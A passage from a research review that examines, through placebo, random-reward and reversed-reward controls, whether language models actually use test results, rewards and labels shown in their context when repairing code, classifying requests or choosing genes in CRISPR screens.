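| Failed program and a notice that it was incorrect (placebo) | 0.688 | 0.709 | 0.802 |
| Failed program and real test output (feedback) | 0.688 | 0.735 | 0.810 |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the failure first (reflection) | 0.688 | 0.743 | 0.828 |

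Feedback minus placebo was +0.000 at 1.5B, +0.026 at 3B and +0.008 at 7B, none of which was statistically significant. Placebo minus resampling was −0.061 at 1.5B (p = 0.006) and −0.069 at 3B (p < 0.001). At 7B the loss was about 0.02, which is within the noise. So the two smaller models did worse when they saw their own failed program than when they started over, and the real test output did not reliably make up the loss.

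Whether feedback appears to help depends on the comparison. At 1.5B, feedback gains 12.2 points over a single attempt, but resampling gains 18.3 points over the same baseline.

Feedback also had an unfair advantage, because the test output quoted failing inputs from the same tests that decided the final score, yet it showed no significant benefit. But the experiment could easily have missed a small one. A difference of 6 points was statistically significant and one of 2.6 points was not, so real test output might raise the 3B model's score by two or three points.

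Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an earlier attempt. When the prompt included the failed program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. A near copy of a failed program will usually fail too. Asking for a diagnosis first reduced the copying somewhat, but with the 1.5B model it used 5.5 times as many output tokens as resampling and solved fewer tasks.

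Verma tested whether long prompts confuse small models regardless of content by adding two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt. The pass rate did not change significantly, which is evidence against this idea, although Verma added the programs to the prompt for the first attempt and not for a retry.

The penalty also appeared in DeepSeek-Coder, a model from another company, at −0.138 for the 1.3B version and −0.045 for the 6.7B version. Across six configurations, models with higher first-attempt pass rates had smaller penalties (a correlation of 0.96), and Verma infers that anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is better. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because retries happen only on tasks that the first attempt failed, so a model that fails fewer tasks has less room to show a penalty. Dividing each penalty by the share of tasks failed gives 17% for the small DeepSeek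 model and 11% for the large one, a much narrower gap, and the correlation drops to about 0.6. The 7B Qwen model still has the smallest penalty, at roughly 7%.

### A placebo with the shape of a test report

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, built a placebo that resembles real test output, whereas a one-line notice is shorter and looks nothing like it. The study used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights and gave each model only tasks where none of its eight earlier programs had passed the public tests. This left 290 combinations of task and model. In each condition the model wrote four new programs. A success had to pass a further set of tests that no prompt quoted, so a model couldn't succeed just by writing the displayed answers into its code.

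Real feedback consisted of up to six bullet points, each stating a failed test with its input and output. For the placebo, İşcan kept the failed program, the wording around it and the number of bullets, but replaced the test facts with general requirements from a fixed list. Software checked that no placebo bullet contained a function name, a test value or anything else that identified the task. Prompts averaged 1,483 characters with real feedback and 1,476 with the placebo.

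| What the prompt adds to the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and real facts | 26 |
| Real facts without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and placebo bullets | 11 |
| Failed program alone | 8 |

The content of the feedback did seem to matter here. The model solved 22 cases with real facts but not with the placebo, and 7 with the placebo but not with real facts, a net gain of 15 (p = 0.0041 after correction for multiple tests). It did barely better with the placebo than with the failed program alone.

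The prompts with a failed program also ended with an instruction to write a corrected, different solution, and that instruction might have been why the models solved fewer cases. In a follow-up, İşcan added the instruction to the original prompt without any program. The models solved 23 cases, close to the 26 they solved with plain resampling and far more than the 8 they solved with the failed program alone. The drop therefore came from the program or from the length it added to the prompt, but the study could not separate the two.

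When the prompt gave real facts but left out the program, the models succeeded only 15 times. Anchoring on old code can't explain that result, because the prompt contained none. The difference suggests that these very small models sometimes handle a list of failed tests badly, though İşcan did not plan a formal test of it.

The gain over the placebo has not held up well. In a separate sample of 60 cases, real facts did worse than the placebo by 2 cases. A later follow-up used 69 cases chosen because an earlier program had passed at least a third of the public tests. These cases should have favored repair, since the programs were already partly right, but the gain was 1 case (p = 0.50). İşcan reports both results and calls the original finding "internally strong but externally unstable".

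### How far the two placebo studies agree

In both studies, a small model does worse when its own failed program is in the prompt than when it starts fresh, and adding real test results does not make it do better than blind resampling. Repair and resampling tied at 26 in İşcan's study, but this result is a little more favorable to repair than it looks, because each method solved 20 cases that the other missed. The comparison is also a hard test for resampling, which had already failed eight times on each task.

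İşcan found that true test results beat a placebo by 15 in 290, while Verma found no detectable difference, but the two results are compatible. Both studies tested two of the same models on MBPP+. Among 47 tasks that the 1.5B Qwen model had repeatedly failed, it solved 6 with İşcan's true test results and 2 with the placebo. Four extra successes would add about one point to the pass rate over the whole benchmark, too small a gain for Verma's experiment to detect. The 1.3B DeepSeek model solved 6 and 1 in a sample of 60 from the 171 tasks that it had repeatedly failed. That would come to about four points over the whole benchmark, and Verma measured a gain of 2.4 points for this model, which was not significant. True test results may therefore help a small model slightly on its hardest tasks, but the only evidence for this is one positive result that was not repeated in two smaller samples.

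Neither placebo contained false information, but other experiments introduce it by attaching random or reversed rewards to a model's programs or by swapping the recorded scores of a debugging agent's patches.

### Stronger models

People use much larger models than these for serious programming. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven larger models and reported that self-repair helped all of them. For four of the seven, Arimbur also compared up to five attempts with repair against five independent samples on HumanEval's 164 Python problems.

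| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by resampling | Repair tokens | Resampling tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |

Repair did worse than fresh sampling on the weakest model, equally well on another, and better on the other two, and it used fewer tokens on all four. Arimbur concludes that as models get better at diagnosing errors, the information in an error message becomes more useful than the variety of fresh samples.

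Arimbur acknowledges that the two methods differ in randomness as well as in feedback, so the design does not isolate the effect of that information. Repair used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, while the independent samples used a temperature of 0.8, which makes the output fairly random. Greedy decoding may produce a better first program, but it also makes the retries less varied, so the bias could go either way. Running repair at 0.8 as well would remove the problem.

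Arimbur's study also had no placebo. Verma's results suggest that a failed program harms a more capable model's performance less, and that alone could let repair catch up even if the error messages contributed nothing. This would not explain a clear win, but the wins here are small. Repair's lead with Llama 3.3 70B is four problems, or 2.4 points. When Arimbur ran the same model with the same repair prompt a second time in another part of the study, its score after two repairs was 87.8% instead of 90.9%, a larger difference than repair's lead.

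The token comparison favors repair because repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while resampling drew five programs for every problem, including those it solved on the first try. With Llama 3.3 70B, resampling wrote 5 × 164 = 820 programs at about 282 tokens each. If it had also stopped at the first success, and its first samples had solved 136 problems, as the first greedy attempts did, it would have needed between 237 and 276 programs. That is roughly 67,000 to 78,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for repair. Hard problems probably need longer programs, which would raise the estimate somewhat, but by the same calculation resampling uses fewer tokens than repair for all four models.

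Some of the larger repair gains in the study probably have little to do with debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 17.1 points on HumanEval, the most of any model, but its initial score was low partly because its written reasoning interfered with the software that extracts the code. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of 50 harder contest problems at first and eight after repair, and Arimbur attributes the initial failures partly to the required input and output format. An error message that reveals a formatting mistake is feedback, but learning the format once is much easier than working out why an algorithm is wrong. Arimbur left both Gemini models out of the comparison with resampling.

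In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, a better-controlled study of larger models, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) found that feedback helped more. They tested thirteen open models with up to 120 billion parameters, each as both student and teacher. After a wrong answer, the student tried again, up to ten attempts in total. It saw its earlier work with no feedback, with its own feedback, or with feedback from a teacher. On Codeforces programming problems, the average gain over the first attempt was 17.8 points with no feedback, 23.8 with the student's own feedback and 35.1 with the best teacher for each student.

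The first of those figures shows again how much a model can gain without feedback. The other 17.3 points overstate the effect of information for two reasons. Cupiał and colleagues used the results to pick the best teacher for each student, and the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. A strong teacher can also add ideas from its own knowledge of the problem, as the programmers could in Olausson's study, so its comments contain more than a report on the attempt. The design also has no blind resampling, and anchoring may have hurt the uncommented retries.

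No one seems to have published a placebo-controlled repair experiment on the frontier models of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from a study that took test results away altogether. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 200 real bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from public software projects. In one condition, the agents could run tests freely. In another, they could read and edit the code, but the prompt forbade running tests and the software the tests needed was missing.

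Running tests raised the share of bugs fixed by an average of 1.25 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. On one half of the benchmark, Claude Code fixed 64% of the bugs when it ran tests and 63% when it didn't, using 56% fewer tokens without them. This is stronger evidence that running tests helped little than a comparison at equal token use would be, because the agents with feedback also had the larger token budget.

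Recall could produce the same result, because an agent that has memorized the published fix doesn't need to run anything. Lin and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating the comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model whose training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified, the source of half the bugs. It fixed 10% with or without tests. But SWE-bench Verified was selected from a benchmark released in 2023, and the fixes were public even before then, so the model's training data could still include them. Repeating the comparison on newly written bugs would be a better test for recall.

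The agents' failures suggest another reason why the tests helped so little. For between 81% and 100% of the bugs that the commercial agents failed to fix, the attempted fix passed the tests that the agent chose to run but failed the official ones. In those cases, the test results gave the model no sign of the remaining error.

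## True, random and reversed rewards for a model's own attempts

Unlike the placebos in the code-repair studies, a false score can mislead the model. Researchers have mostly tested false scores in in-context reinforcement learning, where the model usually gets only a number for each attempt. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. In each round, the software prompts the model with the task description, the stored attempts with their rewards, and an instruction such as "produce a response that can achieve higher rewards". It then scores the new attempt and stores it for the next round.

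In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards change the weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. If in-context reinforcement learning works similarly, a high score should make the model more likely to repeat an attempt or build on it, and reversing the scores should reverse that tendency. If the model mainly copies what it sees, the attempts in its context should strongly affect its output, and their scores should have little effect.

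### Wrong labels in few-shot prompts

The same dispute arose earlier over few-shot prompting, where the prompt gives several solved examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new case. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, accuracy usually fell by no more than 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences often lowered accuracy more, by 3 to 16 points. The examples seemed to help mostly by showing the kind of text to expect, the available labels and the answer format, which is close to what Pan and colleagues later called task recognition.

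But when there are two possible labels, random ones are right about half the time, so they give no consistent evidence for either the usual meaning of the labels or the opposite one. A model that took them fully into account could reasonably fall back on what it had already learned.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label instead. Small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 against the original labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%; a model that followed the reversed labels perfectly would have scored 9.7%. Training a model to follow instructions made it rely more on the labels' usual meanings. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version never fell clearly below chance.

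Smaller models can also end up in between. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B classified 92.5% of film-review sentences correctly after eight correct examples and 47.4% after eight reversed ones. The second figure is close to chance, so the reversed examples disrupted the old meaning without establishing the new one. Eight examples may have been too few, since accuracy was still falling as the number rose to eight and Wei's prompts held 16 per label. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) also concludes that labels in the prompt affect predictions, but that preferences from training persist and labels near the end of the prompt count for more.

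If a model performs as well with random rewards as with true ones, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't use the rewards, and much weaker than if it performs as well with reversed rewards.

### Guessing labels from right-or-wrong feedback

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) replaced the ready-made examples with the model's own guesses. In most of its tasks, the model reads a user's request, such as a bank customer's "It declined my transfer", and labels the intent behind it. The feedback indicates whether the label was right but never reveals the correct one, and the next request is different. The prompt doesn't list the possible labels, of which there are 77 in the Banking77 dataset and 150 in CLINC150.

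The simple method puts all past answers in the prompt. A variant keeps only the correct ones. A third method includes each stored answer in a prompt with 10% probability, so every prompt shows a different subset. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 test requests at the start and after 10,000 rounds.

| What the prompt shows | Banking77, simple | Banking77, random subsets | CLINC150, simple | CLINC150, random subsets |
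|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start) | 15 | 17 | 9 | 25 |
| Correct answers only | 65 | 66 | 84 | 81 |
| All answers, true feedback | 18 | 46 | 17 | 58 |
| All answers, no feedback | 3 | 31 | 6 | 39 |
| All answers, inverted feedback | 10 | 28 | 10 | 45 |

The simple method worked well only when software removed the wrong answers. The prompt then contained only correctly labeled requests, making it an ordinary few-shot prompt built from the model's own answers. The software needed the rewards to identify the correct answers, but the model may not have needed the praise in its prompt. An experiment that kept the filter but removed the words of praise would show whether it did.

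Monea and colleagues describe the gains with no feedback or inverted feedback as negligible, which is true of the simple method but not of the one that used random subsets. With random subsets, accuracy on CLINC150 rose by 20 points under inverted feedback and by 14 points with none, so seeing requests paired with guessed labels helped by itself. True feedback still finished ahead of no feedback, by 15 points on Banking77 and 19 points on CLINC150. Both conditions kept right and wrong answers, so filtering out wrong answers cannot explain the gap. This is the best evidence in the study that the model itself used the feedback.

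A further experiment replaced each label with a meaningless string such as "label_1042". Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 rose from 0.8% to 27.6% when the prompt kept only correct answers, but did not improve without rewards. A request contains no clue to its label's number, so neither general knowledge nor exposure to more requests could raise accuracy.

Monea and colleagues conclude that models have trouble learning from their mistakes. Part of the trouble is that a mistake in this task provides little information. If 150 labels are equally likely, learning that a guess was right provides log₂(150), or about 7.2 bits, while learning that it was wrong provides log₂(150/149), or about 0.01 bits. Even an ideal learner would gain little from a long list of wrong guesses, but the list would not harm it, whereas wrong guesses clearly harmed the simple method.

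### Zeroed rewards and the best score so far

Song and colleagues claim more broadly that scores alone are enough for a model to improve at open-ended tasks. They gave GPT-4.1 100 problems from the Game of 24, with 50 attempts at each. After every attempt, they used a second prompt to have the same model rate each step from 0 to 3 by how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24, and these ratings served as the rewards. The instructions alternated between requests for a completely different answer and for one that would earn a higher reward. The loop solved 90% of the problems, compared with 49% for independent attempts, even with a perfect checker choosing the best one.

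Both figures count a problem as solved if any attempt so far has solved it. Song and colleagues also plot their ablations as a running maximum, which is the best score on each problem up to that round, averaged over problems. This curve rises whenever a later attempt happens to beat all the earlier ones, which can occur by luck. In their baseline of repeated independent attempts, it rose from 6% after one attempt to 49%, although the model never saw a result. The gap between two methods' running maxima can still be informative if both had the same number of attempts, but the upward slope of either curve isn't. An appendix plots the score of each attempt separately, which is a better way to look for improvement.

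Song and colleagues ran two ablations of the rewards. Setting every reward to 0 lowered performance. Removing the rewards from the prompt and asking only for an answer different from the earlier ones also did significantly worse than the full method, so variety alone does not explain the gain.

However, a rating of 0 in the Game of 24 means that the remaining numbers cannot reach 24, so the altered prompt labeled every step the model had tried as hopeless, including the good ones. The drop therefore combines the loss of true information with the harm done by false information. Shuffling the ratings among the attempts would have kept the mix of high and low scores.

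Song and colleagues also designed a task to rule out recall. They took 30 papers published after GPT-4.1-mini's training data ends, gave the model only the titles, and asked for the abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the generated one. The loop reached 0.59 over 200 rounds, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent samples. The model could not have memorized these abstracts, and extra tries do not account for the difference. But a recall score favors longer abstracts, since more words cover more of the target. The model could have improved by learning that longer abstracts score higher, or its abstracts could have grown because each new one was modeled on the last. The test did not include runs with zeroed or shuffled scores, which would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

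Measurements inside a model give more direct evidence that rewards have some effect. Song and colleagues randomly labeled stored attempts with a reward of 1 or 10 and measured the response of Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the components that determine how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text. In 597 of 2,048 heads, attention to an attempt varied with its label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Since the labels were random, the quality of the attempts cannot explain this. The labels therefore affect the model's internal processing, but attention can change without changing the answer.

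### Reversed scores in a growing memory

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran most of the missing arms. Their main model, Qwen-3.5-9B, made 50 attempts at each of 40 Python problems from HumanEval+ and 40 from MBPP+, and 10 attempts at each of 40 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. A program's reward was the share of tests it passed. For the programming tasks, each prompt included up to ten earlier attempts, drawn at random from the memory.

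One arm showed the true rewards. A second reversed them, so a program passing 90% of its tests appeared to pass 10%. A third drew rewards at random from those that had occurred, and a fourth showed the attempts without rewards. The last arm was blind resampling.

The model clearly beat blind resampling on all three benchmarks, whether rewards were true, random, reversed or absent. Random rewards and no rewards gave about the same curve as true ones. Reversed rewards ended slightly below true ones on the programming tasks, but much closer to them than to blind resampling. The curves show the average score in each round, not the best so far, so the model's attempts did improve, but very little of that improvement came from the information in the rewards.

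True rewards may still have some effect. On MBPP+, the final score was 2.8 points higher with true rewards than with random ones (95% confidence interval −4.2 to 9.8). On HumanEval+, it was 3.7 points higher with true rewards than with no rewards (interval −5.6 to 13). Kwon and colleagues rightly call the arms indistinguishable and do not claim that the effect is zero.

Showing earlier programs helped in Kwon's study but hurt Verma's smaller models. Verma showed only failed programs and counted a task as solved if any retry passed, whereas Kwon used a memory containing both good and bad programs and scored the average quality of attempts. Copying earlier programs can raise that average while making attempts less varied, which reduces the benefit of retrying.

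The rise in the average when the prompt shows no scores is harder to explain, because copying stored attempts at random would not change the average. The model may have recognized the better programs, combined several of them, or picked up something general such as the expected format. The last explanation is plausible because the model's average score in a related test on MBPP was only about 0.25, whereas Verma's older 7B model solved 71% of the tasks at the first try. Format errors or the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may partly explain the low score. If so, a stored attempt could help by showing how to answer, whatever its score.

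Two smaller experiments gave more evidence that rewards help. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", reversed rewards did worse than true ones. On the programming tasks, filling the prompt with the highest-scoring attempts worked better than using the lowest-scoring ones. As in Monea's study, rewards were useful when software used them to decide what the model saw.

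### Five fixed attempts with different scores

A growing memory has the problem described for the four arms, because each arm holds different attempts after a few rounds. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that varied only the rewards. They drew five attempts for each problem by blind resampling and showed the same five in every arm. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs.

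A pair counted as reward-sensitive if true rewards beat blind resampling, random rewards and reversed rewards. Only 14 pairs (3.9%) met that standard. In 133 pairs (36.9%), true rewards beat blind resampling but failed to beat random rewards, reversed rewards or both. In the other 213 (59.2%), true rewards did not beat blind resampling.

The number 14 is too small to show, as it seems to, that the content of the rewards made no difference. If the content made no difference, true, random and reversed rewards would be equivalent, and each would come first about a third of the time. True rewards would then come first in about 49 of the 147 improved pairs by chance. The expected number is somewhat higher, up to about 74, because these pairs were chosen for having a good result with true rewards. Getting only 14 by chance is extremely unlikely, and it makes little sense to suppose that true rewards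 were harmful.

Ties are the likely explanation. The classification puts a pair in the second group whenever true rewards fail to beat one of the false kinds, even if the scores are equal. On a short Python problem, a model that sees five attempts may solve it every time under all three kinds of reward. Such a tie doesn't show whether the model would use a reward when it needed one. If only about 42 of the 147 pairs had a clear winner, luck alone would give true rewards about 14 wins. If only 20 had one, 14 wins would be about twice as many as expected by luck. The published counts do not show how many pairs had a clear winner.

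The 213 unimproved pairs are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Some problems are so easy that blind resampling already solves them every time. On others, all five stored attempts may have failed. The true rewards are then all 0 and the reversed rewards all 1, so neither set distinguishes one attempt from another. A fairer count would include only problems where the stored attempts had different scores and the model succeeded on some but not all of its tries.

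The growing-memory experiment, analyzed with the same three categories, gave a different result on MBPP+. Reward-sensitive tasks made up half of all improved tasks, but 40 tasks are too few to support a strong conclusion.

The result is also limited to small and mid-sized models. The three open models had between 4 and 9 billion parameters, and the commercial ones were GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two smallest open models improved on only 20 of their 120 pairs, and GPT-5-mini on 39 of its 60. Wei and colleagues found that only large models followed reversed labels, and the same could be true of reversed rewards. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no very large models.

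### How strongly a displayed attempt invites copying

Task scores are a blunt measure, so Kwon and colleagues also measured how likely the model was to reproduce a particular stored program. They placed ten attempts in the prompt and computed a leave-one-out difference:

ΔLOO = log p(attempt | task, all ten attempts) − log p(attempt | task, the other nine)

Each log-probability is an average over the program's tokens. A positive difference means that showing the model a program makes it more likely to write that program again. Another measure is the number of exact repeats, ignoring differences in layout, among 500 new programs generated per condition.

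| What the prompt shows | ΔLOO, worst attempt | ΔLOO, best attempt | Repeats of the worst | Repeats of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Same, with this attempt's reward reversed | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Displaying the worst program raised its log-probability by 0.416 per token, which multiplies the probability of a typical token by about 1.5. Adding a reward changed that figure by at most 0.058, about 14% of the effect of displaying the program. Every change went in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts. True rewards made the worst program less likely and the best one more likely, and reversing a program's reward had the opposite effect. So the model responds to rewards, and its response satisfies the direction clause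 of the causal definition.

The figure of 0.058 compares a reversed reward with no reward. Comparing a reversed reward with a true one gives a larger difference of 0.474 − 0.360 = 0.114, or 27% of the effect of display. The reward had a larger effect than display on how often the model actually copied the best program. Displaying the program without rewards raised the repeat rate by 0.7 points, and adding the true rewards raised it by another 1.2.

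These percentages are too rough for fine comparisons. The paper's appendix gives a repeat rate of 2.4%, not 1.6%, for the best program with its reward reversed. That difference is more than half the size of the effect in question.

Position in the prompt mattered more than any change to the rewards. Moving the best program to the end of the list raised its repeat rate from 3.0% to 13.2% (14.9% in the appendix). Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that order matters more than reward, consistent with Kossen and colleagues' finding about labels near the end of a prompt. But moving the worst program to the end raised its repeat rate only from 2.5% to 3.2%. If position alone were responsible, both rates should have risen sharply. Either a high reward made the model more likely to copy the last program, or the quality of the code did. Placing the best program last with a reversed reward would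 distinguish between these explanations, but none of the published conditions does that.

When the model wrote a short thought before its answer, it repeated the best program 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%. This result is also ambiguous, because writing the thought may have led the model to use the rewards or to detect the bugs.

Instructions to avoid copying had little effect. With no memory, 16.3% of new programs happened to match one of the ten attempts, and this rose to 34.3% when the prompt included them. Marking all ten as total failures reduced the rate only to about 27%, and telling the model to try a different direction reduced it only to about 30%. Kwon and colleagues conclude that storing failures may encourage a model to repeat them. Replacing the raw attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong reduced the rate to about 12%.

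However, counting exact repeats is a narrow measure of learning. A good programmer who sees a solution that passes nine tests out of ten would fix the faulty line and keep the rest. This is the most sensible use of the reward, but it would not count as a repeat.

### Scrambled attempts

If the scores contribute so little, most of the benefit must come from the attempts themselves. Kwon and colleagues damaged the stored attempts to find out which features mattered. They reordered the middle lines of programs, alternated lines from two programs, or inserted a stray token that stopped the code from running.

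| What the memory holds | Average score on MBPP |
|---|---|
| Fresh attempts at the same task | 0.250 |
| Attempts from an earlier run of the loop | 0.245 |
| The same, with lines reordered | 0.243 |
| The same, with two programs interleaved | 0.251 |
| The same, with a stray token | 0.242 |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 |
| Random code tokens | 0.102 |

None of the damage lowered the score, but this does not establish that the model relies on the surface form of an attempt and not on its meaning, as Kwon and colleagues infer. In their published example of interleaving, both parent programs are correct solutions to the same problem, and the broken result still contains the name of the method, the right formula and most of the right lines. A person who knew Python could learn a lot from it. The two conditions that halved the score, random tokens and solutions to other problems, destroy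 that content.

The table also has no row for an empty memory, so it cannot show whether any of these memories helped. If the model would have scored 0.25 with no memory, the intact attempts gave no benefit that scrambling could remove.

The same experiment in ScienceWorld provides even weaker evidence. Average scores ranged from −32 to −68 in a game with a maximum of 100, which means many episodes ended in the game's large penalty for fatal errors. The model scored −42.2 when given attempts from an earlier run of the loop and −43.0 when given attempts at a different task. Because its own history was no more useful than unrelated attempts, scrambling that history is unlikely to reveal much.

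### Labels that nobody can guess and programs that anyone can read

Inverting the feedback removed most of the gain in Monea's study but hardly any in Kwon's. Much of this apparent conflict may come from how much an attempt reveals without its score. A guess of "label_1042" gives no clue to whether it is right, so the model can learn that only from the reward. A program shows its method, its structure and often a visible bug, so a model that knows Python can judge and improve it without the reward, which only summarizes something the model can partly see for itself.

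Monea's own experiments support this explanation. Without any rewards, the random-subset method improved by about 14 points when the labels were meaningful, but this gain disappeared when they were meaningless. The model family and procedure were the same, and the main difference was whether the model could guess the answer.

Other differences between the studies could also contribute. Monea's feedback was a sentence ("is wrong! You can do better!"), while Kwon's was usually a number. When Kwon tested feedback in words, reversed rewards became more harmful. Monea's loop ran for thousands of rounds on different requests, so a correct label could help with many later ones, whereas Kwon's model faced the same problem each time with five or ten scored attempts. Kwon's programming prompt also told the model to return only code, so models without a separate reasoning stage had no chance to compare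 the scores before answering.

A network can learn to use rewards in its context if it is trained on tasks that require this. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to find a hidden reward in many simulated grids. After encountering the reward once in a new grid with unfamiliar sensory signals, it could navigate to it almost perfectly, often by a shorter route than the one it had been shown. In this task, too, the answer cannot be worked out without having seen the reward. The result is only weak evidence about language models that had no such training, but it shows that a network can learn from rewards while its weights stay fixed.

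Researchers could test the explanation on programs by adding a requirement that the model cannot infer from the task description or the code. For example, the tests might expect dates with the day first in half of the problems and the month first in the other half, while the model sees only its programs and their scores. A model that uses the rewards should settle on the right order for each problem when the rewards are true and the wrong order when they are reversed. If the programs were still the same under both kinds of reward, it would be hard to attribute the result to tasks that were too easy to judge by eye.

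## Gene screens with shuffled results

A gene's name gives a biologist some idea of what the gene does, but only an experiment can show whether switching it off changes a particular kind of cell. A language model that chooses genes to test can therefore guess part of the answer from prior knowledge but has to get the rest from results, so gene screens are a good way to measure how much each contributes.

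Researchers run a gene screen to find which genes affect a property of a cell, such as how much of an immune signal it releases. They use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch off a different gene in each group of cells, then measure that property. A gene is a hit if switching it off changes the measurement by more than a set threshold. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, and anywhere from a handful to a few thousand may be hits. Testing every gene is expensive, so a laboratory can instead test a batch and use the results to choose the next one.

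Researchers test language models on this task by replaying completed screens. The model names a batch of genes, and software looks up their recorded results. Copying earlier attempts complicated the code studies, but it can't help here because naming a gene a second time earns no credit.

### What a model knows before the first result

Biologists have written about a large share of human genes, so a model trained on their papers starts with a strong prior. Genes work in groups. POLR2A and POLR2B, for example, encode two parts of the same enzyme, so if losing one matters, losing the other often does too. Some genes are essential to almost every cell and are hits in many screens.

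The description of a screen can also reveal likely hits. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a screen for genes that protect cancer cells from a drug when researchers make the genes more active. According to the description, the drug blocks the protein GPX4. The first 99 genes, chosen before any results came in, included GPX4 and 11 other hits.

*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the agent that started the argument over gene screens. The agent gives a language model the goal of the screen and the results so far, and asks which genes to test next. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found an average of 21% more hits than the best conventional method after five rounds of 128 genes. The lead was largest in the early rounds, when the conventional methods had little data and no knowledge of biology to use. On a screen that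 was unpublished at the time, the agent found 13.0% of all hits, compared with 6.9% for the best conventional method. That lead could come from general biological knowledge, but not from leaked results.

Roohani and colleagues also ran a control on one screen, with 30 rounds of 32 genes each. One version of the agent saw the goal and the results, another saw only the goal, and a third saw only the results. The version that saw both did best. The goal-only version started well, but the results-only version later overtook it. This suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did use the results, at least over many rounds.

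### True and shuffled results over five rounds

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, reran the agent without its optional tools and shuffled the results. They gave each tested gene another gene's measurement and also scrambled which genes counted as hits. The table shows the average number of hits over five runs, each with five rounds of 128 genes from a pool of more than 18,000. The first figure in each pair is for true results and the second is for shuffled ones. IL2 and IFNG are screens for genes that affect two immune signals.

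| Screen | Random choice | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 23.8 | 59.4 / 57.6 | 39.4 / 37.0 | 33.2 / 29.0 |
| IFNG | 26.0 | 78.8 / 79.4 | 44.0 / 51.0 | 26.2 / 32.4 |
| Carnevale | 35.0 | 43.8 / 42.0 | 32.4 / 31.6 | 27.2 / 29.0 |
| Sanchez | 32.2 | 31.6 / 33.8 | 23.2 / 30.8 | 26.4 / 24.2 |
| Sanchez Down | 34.6 | 51.8 / 57.6 | 43.6 / 45.0 | 26.0 / 35.4 |

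The models found more hits with true results than with shuffled ones in only 6 of the 15 comparisons. Claude averaged one fewer hit with true results, but it found two to three times as many hits as random choice on IL2 and IFNG. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' choices come from prior knowledge and that feedback has no effect on their performance.

Classical methods showed that the results did contain usable information. Gupta and colleagues tried a Gaussian process and a linear model, both of which learn to predict a gene's result from a list of numbers describing the gene. These numbers came from inside the language model, so the classical methods had access to some of the same knowledge. On IL2, the Gaussian process found 147.8 hits, while the agent found 39.4 with Llama and 33.2 with Qwen. On IFNG, the Gaussian process did worse than random choice, but the linear model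 found 72 hits with Llama's numbers and 74 with Qwen's. (The Gaussian process has the same five scores with Llama's numbers as with Qwen's, which would be a strange coincidence, so one set may be a copying error.) In another set of runs, the linear model beat random choice on all five screens.

Gupta and colleagues then combined the two approaches. The language model named five promising genes per round, and software filled the batch with similar ones. With Claude 4 Sonnet, this method found up to 179.4 hits on IL2, compared with 76 when software picked the five genes at random. The model's prior clearly helped, even if software did most of the searching that followed.

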